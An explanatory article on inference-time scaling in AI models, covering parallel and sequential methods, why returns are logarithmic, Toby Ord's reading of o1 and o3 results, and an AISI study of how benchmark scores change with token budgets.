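# How much further inference-time scaling can raise AI capabilities

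## What is inference-time scaling, and what would it mean for it to run out?

Inference-time scaling means raising an AI model's performance by spending more computation on each task after training is over. Inference is the running of a trained model, and the computation it uses is called inference compute or, by many researchers, "test-time compute". Until 2024, AI companies put most of their extra computation into training, a one-time expense, and answers stayed cheap. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worked on the models that changed this. His 2026 Stanford University lecture, *RL for LLMs*, put the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under one cent.

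In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that using ten times more compute for inference often improves performance about as much as using three to ten times more for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This is a rule of thumb at best, because the estimate comes from studies published in 2021 and 2023, before the current kind of model existed. It does explain the interest in inference scaling, because a company that cannot easily build a bigger model can get some of the same benefit by running its existing one for longer.

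### Tokens, calls and reasoning models

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. In one model call, a program sends the model some text and the model generates more, one token at a time. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

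Harder tasks take many calls to the model. An agent is a model that a surrounding program, the scaffold, calls repeatedly so that it can run a command, read the result and continue. Each call usually includes the record of the work so far, so the model reads the same text many times. An agent that makes 1,000 calls with an average record of 100,000 tokens reads 100 million input tokens, however little it writes. Evaluators therefore often set budgets in total tokens, counting everything the model reads, re-reads, reasons with and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses this measure. It is by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

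A reasoning model has learned in training to write out long reasoning before it answers. The training is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a check marks the successful attempts, and the training makes similar attempts more likely. Brown's example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that made 16 attempts per question during training. Its accuracy and the length of its responses rose together as training went on.

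OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known model of this kind. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal step multiplied the compute by a fixed factor. Users do not see the reasoning tokens, but they pay for them at the output-token price.

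### Three ways to spend more

A model can continue a text in several ways at each point, so its possible replies to a question form a tree. Each choice of token is a fork, and each finished answer is the tip of a branch. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this tree to sort inference-time scaling methods by whether they use extra compute to lengthen one path, produce many finished paths, or choose among unfinished ones.

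In sequential (or serial) scaling, a model extends a single line of reasoning. Reasoning models do this as a result of their training, and a developer can also force it, for instance by blocking the marker that ends the model's output. Agents do it across many calls. When the record of their work outgrows the context window, a scaffold can use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary so that work can continue. Sequential scaling is simple to implement because every token goes into one candidate answer, but an early misconception persists unless the model revises its own work.

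Another use of the compute is to make more attempts and choose among them. This is called parallel scaling, because the attempts can run at the same time. The simplest way to choose is by vote, which means taking the most common answer. Minerva, a mathematics model from Google, scored 33.6% on a standard set of problems with a single attempt at each and 50.3% with voting. But according to Brown, the gains from voting flatten before 100 attempts.

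Better ways of choosing among attempts raise scores further. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI changed the method of choosing along with the number of attempts, so these figures do not form a single scaling curve.

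More attempts directly raise coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Turning coverage into a right answer takes a verifier, which decides whether an answer is right and can be a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model. OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra training in programming on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and the system picked 50 using test results and a learned score. It earned 213 points, where a random 50 would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362.14, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection, because the contest's marking in effect served as the verifier. When the verifier is imperfect, more attempts can do harm, because they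 give wrong answers more chances to be accepted.

Search over partial solutions uses compute to score unfinished lines of work, extend the promising ones and drop the rest. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. Its neural network took a board position and estimated how likely a skilled player was to choose each move, and which side would win. The search called the network thousands of times, using its estimates to decide which sequences of moves and replies to explore, and chose better moves than the network could alone. Language-model versions treat each step of reasoning as a move. They need reliable scores for unfinished reasoning, which are harder to get than scores for a finished program, and a bad score can make the search drop a line of reasoning that would have succeeded.

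Practical systems combine these methods. When OpenAI made 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem, each attempt involved long reasoning, and several agents can divide a task between them. These methods need not change the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scaling, which typically leaves no lasting change once the task is over, from test-time learning, in which a system updates its own parameters or memory as it works.

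### From seconds to weeks

Inference-time scaling predates language models. In 2015 Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University played its poker program Claudico against four leading professionals over 80,000 hands and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per 100 hands. Until then, research groups had competed largely by building bigger models, and Brown presents planning during play as what those models lacked. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero likewise reached superhuman strength at Go with search but not without it. Language models had only partial equivalents, such as voting, until OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024.

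Run lengths have grown quickly since. In Brown's account, o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. The experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and scaffolds now operate over days or weeks. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reported that the olympiad system had two 4.5-hour sessions, the same as the student contestants, and no tools. Models were also being tested on problems that take people longer. OpenAI's statement at the time, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, estimated that a top human needs about 0.1 minutes for a problem in an early school-mathematics benchmark, 10 minutes for one on the AIME and 100 minutes for one at the olympiad.

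Token budgets measure compute more precisely than clock time, since an agent may spend part of that time waiting for other programs to finish. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published tests have typically allowed between 16,000 and 16 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. Their own caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens, with the highest for The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

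A short exchange with a chatbot might use 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. A budget of 100 million tokens is 50,000 times larger, or about 4.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Some budgets are already larger. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Adamczewski, Owen and Rein, requires a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, gave most attempts a budget of 1 billion tokens in the original paper and now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt on its leaderboard. A single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days of continuous work and cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. A run may finish well below its budget.

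Token budgets have grown partly because models are being given longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Tasks that would take a person ten times longer used roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around that trend, and AISI has tested it only in those two fields.

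The token budget therefore affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the strongest models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

### What "running out" could mean

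The claim that inference-time scaling is running out can mean that a given model's performance has stopped improving with more inference compute, that new models no longer make use of larger budgets than old ones did, or that larger budgets would improve performance but nobody can pay for them or wait for the results. Evidence for one of these often doesn't support the others.

A model's scaling curve plots its performance against inference compute, usually with compute on a logarithmic axis. The curve plateaus where ten times more compute adds almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by dividing the gain over the last doubling of the compute budget by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, which gives the gain per tenfold increase. They count anything under 1 percentage point as weak remaining growth. A score that rises from 60.0% to 60.2% over the last doubling is growing at about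 0.7 points per tenfold increase, so it has reached a plateau by this convention. If it rises to 60.5% instead, the rate is about 1.7 points and the model still has headroom, meaning that further orders of magnitude of compute would noticeably raise performance.

A curve that is still climbing when the test stops gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. For this reason, Brown argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the ICML machine-learning conference, that evaluators should publish whole curves instead of single scores. A flat curve may not show the model's limit either, since the cause may be a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or a scaffold that handles long records badly. On The Last Ones, two models' curves levelled off, apparently for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5, an older model, seems to have lacked the ability to go further, while Mythos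 Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

Telling whether newer models level off at larger budgets requires comparing curves across model generations. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. If that pattern stopped, each new model might still score higher than its predecessor at every budget, but it would level off at the same budget.

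In February 2025, Ord observed that many techniques of the time reached a plateau that no amount of inference compute could overcome, and that getting past it took substantial research. His example of progress was o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini on a set of abstract puzzles. That comparison combines results from several models, so it is evidence that new models can use more compute, but it gives little evidence of how far any one of them could scale.

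The third possibility is that more inference becomes too expensive or too slow. A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference on every use. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. What counts as too expensive depends on how much the answer is worth. MirrorCode notes that software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Brown asks what people would pay for a new life-saving drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and thinks a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference.

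Prices also fall. Brown suggests that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 a year later, so the cost limit depends partly on the date. Waiting time is a separate constraint, because a model generates a line of reasoning one token at a time and extra chips do little to speed it up.

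## Why does each further gain cost several times more than the last?

Researchers usually plot scaling curves with compute on a logarithmic axis because on an ordinary axis many of them would look almost flat soon after the start. A model might gain 20 percentage points when its compute budget goes from 1 unit to 10, another 20 from 10 to 100, and another 20 from 100 to 1,000. This pattern is called logarithmic returns. The cause is easiest to see in parallel scaling with a reliable verifier.

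### From one problem to a whole benchmark

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

On a single problem, extra attempts quickly raise the chance of success. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1 in 100, then 10 attempts give about a 10% chance of success, 100 give 63%, and 1,000 make success almost certain. Every further 100 attempts cut the remaining chance of failure by nearly two-thirds. The model needs roughly 1/p attempts, or several times that to make success very likely.

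Coverage on a benchmark is the average of this formula over all the problems. It rises much more slowly, because p can differ between problems by factors of many thousands. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's problems have a p between 1 in 10 and 1, another fifth have a p between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and so on down to 1 in 100,000.

| Attempts per problem | Chance of solving one problem with p = 1 in 100 | Coverage of the imagined benchmark |
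|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 63% | 45% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |

After k attempts, the model has solved nearly every problem whose per-attempt success rate p is well above 1/k and almost none whose p is well below it. Making ten times as many attempts lowers this threshold by a factor of ten. Another fifth of the benchmark's problems lie between the old and new thresholds, so coverage rises by about 20 percentage points.

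Raising coverage from 25% to 45% takes 90 extra attempts per problem, going from 45% to 65% takes 900, and going from 65% to 84% takes 9,000. In the middle of the curve, each additional six points requires doubling the total number of attempts.

The curve flattens near the top because few unsolved problems remain. The slope in the middle depends on how widely the problems vary in difficulty. If the same number of problems spanned ten factors of ten in difficulty instead of five, each tenfold increase in attempts would add only about 10 points.

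### Large Language Monkeys

Real models showed this pattern before reasoning models arrived. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. On four of the sets, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. The fifth was SWE-bench Lite, which consists of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects. There, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, made 250 attempts at each issue. Each attempt was a complete agent run, with a scaffold that let the model search and edit the code.

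On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, an average of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The best published system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt, using a mixture of stronger models.

At the recorded average of $0.0072 per attempt, one attempt at each of the 300 issues cost about $2. Five attempts per issue cost $10.80 and solved 29.6%. The full 250 attempts per issue would cost about $540. The first 14 points of improvement therefore required a fivefold increase in cost, and the next 26 required a further fiftyfold increase.

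Although returns on that curve were logarithmic, its low end was good value. One attempt per issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same scaffold solved 24% of issues and cost $39 in total. Five attempts per issue with the cheaper model solved more, for less than a third of the price.

Results on SWE-bench Lite were similar after the team removed the 11.3% of issues it found to have unreliable test suites. Those suites could pass a piece of code on one run and fail it on the next, so each extra attempt was another chance of a lucky pass, which could have accounted for some of the gain.

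These models are now old, and current ones do far better on a single attempt, but the evidence on the shape of the curve is still useful. The shape held across several model families and sizes. Coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over several orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula in which the logarithm of coverage follows a power of the number of attempts. The formula fitted most tasks well but some poorly, notably Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal mathematics proofs.

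### Why failures follow a power law

According to the formula for a single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with more attempts, yet the average failure rate over a benchmark falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest problems. They re-analysed attempts by Pythia, a family of small models, at 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average over all the problems followed a power law, meaning that after k attempts it was proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b.

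They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows such a law if and only if the density of very hard problems, those with p near 0, is proportional to p^(b − 1). After a large number of attempts k, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Under that density, the share of problems with p below any small value is proportional to that value raised to the power b, so substituting 1/k gives a failure rate proportional to k^(−b).

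The exponent b therefore measures how quickly problems become rarer as they get harder. If b is 1, problems with p below 1 in 1,000 are a tenth as common as those with p below 1 in 100, and making ten times as many attempts removes 90% of the remaining failures. If b is close to zero, each tenfold-lower range of p contains nearly as many problems as the one before, and failures fall very slowly as attempts increase.

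Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) measured two such exponents in *More Bang for the Buck*. For a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, b was 0.34. For the SWE-bench Lite attempts that Brown and colleagues had released, it was 0.12. At these values, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about 8 times as many attempts on HumanEval and more than 300 times as many on SWE-bench Lite. Each exponent comes from 2024-era models on a single set of tasks, so the two show how widely the number of attempts needed for further progress can vary, but not how many current models would need.

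The imagined benchmark in the table follows a power law only up to a point. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed that kind of even spread and found that failures eventually fall exponentially, because no problem is harder than a fixed limit. In the table, this happens past 100,000 attempts, when even the hardest problems are likely to be solved. Any real benchmark has a finite number of problems, and therefore a hardest one, so a power law fitted to it describes only part of the curve. Extending the fit far past the measured number of attempts is risky.

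### Spending attempts on the right problems

Part of the rising cost comes from how people distribute attempts across problems. When the exponent b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because a few extremely hard problems dominate the average. A system that keeps working on each problem until it solves it will eventually get stuck on one of these. Meir and colleagues, citing Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), describe exponents below 1 as the more common case.

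Their alternative attempts each unsolved problem once, drops the solved ones, and repeats. A failure is evidence that a problem is hard, so the next attempt is better used on another problem. They proved that this order is optimal when attempts are independent and the problems' difficulties are not known in advance. In a simulation using the SWE-bench Lite attempts, it reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than finishing each issue before starting the next.

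That baseline is easy to beat. Brown and colleagues had already avoided the worst of the waste by giving every issue the same number of attempts. Even with the better order, each further gain on a fixed set of problems takes more attempts. In the simulation, which left out the issues with unreliable tests, solving the first 5% of 266 issues took 95 attempts, and going from 20% to 25% took another 386.

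With an endless supply of new problems, however, the cost per solved problem would stay constant, because the system could always try a new problem instead of returning to a hard one. A company that wants to fix as many bugs as possible from a very long list is close to this position, but someone who needs a particular bug fixed has to spend whatever that bug's p requires.

### Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 charts

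Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) argues that many people were excited by the first results from reasoning models because they had misread the charts. Technical charts more often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which exponential growth looks like a straight line. OpenAI's chart for o1 had a logarithmic horizontal axis instead, so a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially to keep accuracy rising at a steady rate.

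Ord called exponentially rising cost the characteristic signature of brute force, meaning trying the most basic approach again and again. He compared o1's chart with those in *Large Language Monkeys*, which did use brute force. Those curves were also close to straight between about 20% and 80%, so he concluded that nobody could tell from the shape alone whether o1 was using brute force. OpenAI had also left the numbers off its compute axis. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

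The o3 results were hard to compare with o1's because OpenAI had published no results for the two models at the same cost. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that are easy for people, o1 and its earlier versions scored between about 8% and 32%. o3 scored 76% at its cheaper setting and 88% at its expensive one, but these used more than 10 times and more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 setting. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on the benchmark, which raised the score by an unknown amount. Ord put the cost of the top o3 result at about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3.

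Those cost estimates later turned out to be too low. Ord (2025) reported in April that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, had raised its estimate for the cheaper o3 setting from $20 to $200 per task. He presumed that the estimate for the expensive setting had also risen, from $3,000 to $30,000. These changes move o3's points a factor of ten to the right on the chart, making it even harder to compare o3 with o1 at equal cost.

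Ord was right that a score has little meaning without its cost, and that these charts could not separate a better model from a bigger budget. The comparison with brute force is weaker evidence about how o1 works, because a straight line appears whenever the problems vary widely in difficulty and harder ones take more compute. Repeated guessing and careful reasoning could both produce one. He acknowledged that refined methods sometimes have exponential costs too. Comparing o1 with repeated attempts by an ordinary model, on the same problems and at the same cost, would distinguish guessing from reasoning.

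The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which assumes independent attempts, also describes reasoning models poorly. A reasoning model can notice a mistake and try something else, so each failure could raise the chance that the next idea works. Brown and colleagues suggested that letting a model see its earlier attempts might help. In preliminary experiments by Meir and colleagues, spreading independent attempts over many problems beat showing a model its previous wrong answer and asking again. But they worked mostly with small models, and the two methods also allocated attempts differently, so this limited evidence doesn't settle whether seeing earlier attempts helps.

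In posts published in October 2025, Ord (2025) used data from Epoch AI to plot the scores of Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from the AI company Anthropic, on hard mathematics problems against the number of tokens it wrote. He again found a straight line on a logarithmic axis. He then divided the improvement over the presumed base model, an earlier Sonnet without the reasoning training, into the jump from the base model to the line and the climb along the line to its top. The climb accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the total gain on three benchmarks.

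If that division is right, most of the gains from reasoning training on these benchmarks came from longer answers, which cost more to produce. Ord noted that the training made those gains possible. Without it, the base model might have gained little from writing more, so the percentages do not mean that training contributed only the remainder. The division also depends on his assumption about which model was the base.

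### A curve can improve in three ways

According to Ord, a new model's curve on a logarithmic chart can improve by shifting left, rising more steeply or leveling off higher. Each improvement corresponds to a different change in the model's chances of solving individual problems.

A shift to the left means the model reaches every score for a constant fraction of the old cost. This happens if p rises by the same factor on all the hard problems. If every p becomes ten times larger, for example, the model needs a tenth as many attempts. Ord estimated that o1 cost about a third as much as its pre-release version for the same performance. He considered such changes modest because the cost still grows exponentially after a constant discount.

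The models in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al.) improved in this way. Curves for different models from the same family had similar slopes but different horizontal positions, so stronger models started further along nearly the same curve.

Ord seems too dismissive of large or repeated left shifts. In the middle of the imagined benchmark, a tenfold shift raises coverage by 20 points at every budget, and a second one raises it by another 20. Exponential costs are much less of an obstacle if the starting point also improves exponentially from one generation of models to the next.

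With a steeper slope, each tenfold increase in compute improves performance more. Ord gives an example from programs that play games such as chess. A simple program that examines every possible sequence of moves has to do many times more work for each extra move it looks ahead. Alpha-beta pruning skips sequences that cannot affect the decision. This halves the exponent in the amount of work, so the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same compute.

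For a language model, the equivalent is to improve the most on the hardest problems, which narrows the range of difficulty. If the success rate per attempt on the hardest problems in the imagined benchmark rose from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 300, and the others improved in proportion, each tenfold increase in attempts would add about 40 points instead of 20. Ord also pointed to a chart from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, that compared human experts with several 2024 models on machine-learning research tasks. As the time allowed increased, the experts' performance rose more steeply than the models' did.

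A higher ceiling lets the model eventually solve problems that it could not have solved before with any amount of compute. Ord gives the example of a benchmark on which earlier methods stopped at 40% and a new one stops at 80%. In the formula, p for the newly solvable problems rises from zero, or a value too small to matter, to a usable one.

Strict ceilings are rare in theory. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a model that gives every possible text a nonzero chance would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. The practical ceiling is the point where the number of attempts needed becomes unreasonably large, and an experiment of ordinary size cannot locate it. If a model fails a problem 250 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 1.2%, but we can't tell whether it is 1 in 10,000 or zero.

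### What a bounded score leaves out

A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, so a curve can go flat because the model already solves nearly every problem on the test, even if more compute would still help it on harder problems. For the imagined model, p might run evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1 to 1 in 100 on an easy test and from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million on a hard one. Increasing the attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 leaves coverage of the easy test at practically 100% but raises coverage of the hard test from about 25% to 45%. Under AISI's convention, the easy test shows a plateau, although the same model still gains from the same extra compute on the hard test.

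*Large Language Monkeys* reports a similar result. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 126 of 128 problems (98.44%) at least once on a sample from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, so further attempts could add at most two. On a set of competitive programming problems, the same number of attempts raised the much smaller Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1%, leaving most of the problems unsolved.

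Mistakes in a test can also limit scores. The larger Llama model solved all but one of 128 school mathematics problems at least once, and the answer key was wrong for the remaining problem.

These examples make a flat score weaker evidence that a model has reached its limit, but they don't show that hidden gains exist. A model stuck at 40% still has many problems left to solve on the test, so the score's upper limit cannot explain its plateau. Evaluators need harder problems to find out whether a model near 100% can still improve.

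Returns look better on measures without an upper limit. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a budget 20 times larger made the time horizon about seven times longer, which is less than proportional but much faster than logarithmic growth. Part of the difference arises because a percentage score counts problems, which may be spread thinly over a huge range of difficulty, while a time horizon tracks difficulty itself.

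The value of an answer is also not proportional to the score. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a response on LessWrong, accepts that logarithmic returns probably limit inference scaling in everyday use, but adds that they may matter much less if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The post expresses uncertainty about whether such thresholds exist. For a buyer with one valuable problem, a benchmark's average slope is a poor guide to whether the expensive query is worth making, because the cost depends on that problem's own p, which nobody knows in advance.

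## Where do performance curves flatten in current tests?

The token budget at which extra compute stops helping varies widely between benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026 in closely matching set-ups. The models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens on a set of medical conversations, but were still improving at 10 million tokens on command-line tasks.

### How AISI tested the models

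The main experiment tested six models, three from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), on five benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In SWE-Bench Pro, it changes the code of real software projects. HealthBench Hard consists of medical conversations, which a grader scores against physicians' checklists, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many fields. The fifth benchmark was FrontierMath, from which the team used 12 problems. It used between 86 and 100 tasks from each of the others. The team also reused AISI's earlier results on 71 short cybersecurity tasks and on The Last Ones, and these results brought the number of models to 12.

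The scaffold compacted the record of a run once it reached 130,000 tokens. On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. Without feedback, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved each answer. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was right and ended the run at the first fully correct one. Each model made five runs per task under each condition. To prevent endless repetition, the scaffold stopped a run when another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

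A run earned credit from its first correct submission, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one, so the curves can never fall. Without feedback, they measure whether a model ever produced a right answer, which it may do without knowing which of its answers is right. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models tended to find a good answer and then abandon it.

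### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To see what ordinary tests miss, the team compared scores at the largest commonly used budget with scores at its own budget cap. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
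| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ± values show the spread around each average. On FrontierMath and HLE, the spread is almost as large as the gain, so some models gained far more than others. Each of the 12 FrontierMath problems counts for 8.3 points, so the average gain there is between one and two extra problems.

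McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on both software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond the usual budgets. That fits SWE-Bench Pro, but the Terminal-Bench gain looks small mainly because the budget rose only 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. The 1.3-point gain corresponds to about 9 points per tenfold increase, although given the spread it could be anywhere from about 2 to 16.

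The last column is approximate for two other reasons. Published tests on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro usually limit time or turns (calls to the model), so the team estimated the equivalent token budgets from its own runs. The usual limits for HLE and HealthBench count only the tokens a model writes.

### Which curves were still rising

The team counts a curve as flat when its slope over the last doubling of the token budget is below 1 point per tenfold increase. By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, all ten on the short cybersecurity tasks at 50 million, and three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million. These results fit Noam Brown's view that models plateau only at very large budgets, but on HealthBench all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

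The other three benchmarks gave mixed results. On HLE, no model levelled off before the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback all of the six models except Opus 4.6 did so before 5 million. With feedback, Opus 4 also kept improving. On FrontierMath, the split between older and newer models was less clear without feedback.

SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were above the threshold with and without feedback, Opus 4.5 only without it and Opus 4.6 only with it. Chance could explain these results. The threshold, a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase, is a rise of just 0.3 points over the last doubling. Each model made 500 runs per condition, so one run is worth 0.2 points, and two late successes are enough to turn a plateau into a rising curve. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per condition, one late success is enough. The threshold separates Terminal-Bench from HealthBench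 well, but it is too sensitive to distinguish nearly flat curves from flat ones.

### What newer models changed

Newer models generally scored higher at the cap, and McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks that are successful, and efficiency concerns how many tokens it writes before solving a task.

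Gains in reach and reliability are both increases in p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. Reach covers tasks where p had been close to zero, and reliability covers tasks that the model could already solve some of the time. Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones. It grew most on FrontierMath, where the fitted model's estimate for a problem of average difficulty is about 63 percentage points higher for the newest system than for the oldest, and least on SWE-Bench Pro, by under 4 points. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

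Token efficiency improved on only four of the six benchmarks. On tasks they could solve, the newest models wrote about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest for the short cybersecurity tasks, two-thirds as many for Terminal-Bench and four-fifths as many for SWE-Bench Pro. There was no clear change on FrontierMath or HLE. Newer models solve harder tasks, which could hide savings, so the team repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model had solved. The general result held, though the saving on cybersecurity tasks shrank from about 75% to 60%.

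Once they had started to solve tasks, newer models also tended to gain more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens on Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and the cybersecurity tasks. The gain hardly changed on the other three benchmarks. The evidence for an increase is weakest on FrontierMath, because it rests on 12 public problems that may have been in newer models' training data.

Making a model larger may not have the same effect as making it newer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model on a shape-packing puzzle, with 50 million tokens per run. The larger models levelled off earlier and did not climb more steeply, although their results varied less from run to run. An earlier plateau could just mean that a model finds its best packing sooner. The comparison covers one puzzle, and the models ran on different companies' servers.

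A test at a single small token budget can rank models in the wrong order. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models on three reasoning benchmarks, with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. The models' ranking changed with the limit on all three benchmarks.

### Feedback and parallel runs

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The next table shows the gains with and without feedback, and compares one long run with ten shorter runs that have the same total token allowance.

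| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback (points) | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback (points) | Solved by one run | Solved by at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |

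Feedback made the biggest difference on HLE, where the model had no tools for checking its answers. Telling the model that an answer was wrong kept it looking for another. The effect on SWE-Bench Pro was smaller but statistically significant, and the differences in eventual success on the other three benchmarks were not significant. Users who ask hard questions usually cannot tell the model whether its answer is right, so the HLE figure without feedback is closer to ordinary use.

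Few runs used up their token budget. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. On Terminal-Bench, 66% ended this way and the rest exhausted the budget. No HealthBench run without feedback used 10 million tokens, so the long flat stretch of that curve doesn't show that models worked through that many and gained nothing. The models settled on an answer early and, in this scaffold, produced nothing new afterward.

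Separate runs can avoid this problem because each one starts afresh. Ten runs scored 19 points higher on HLE than one run with the same total token allowance. However, this comparison favours the ten runs, which probably used more of the allowance, since single runs often stopped with most of their tokens unspent.

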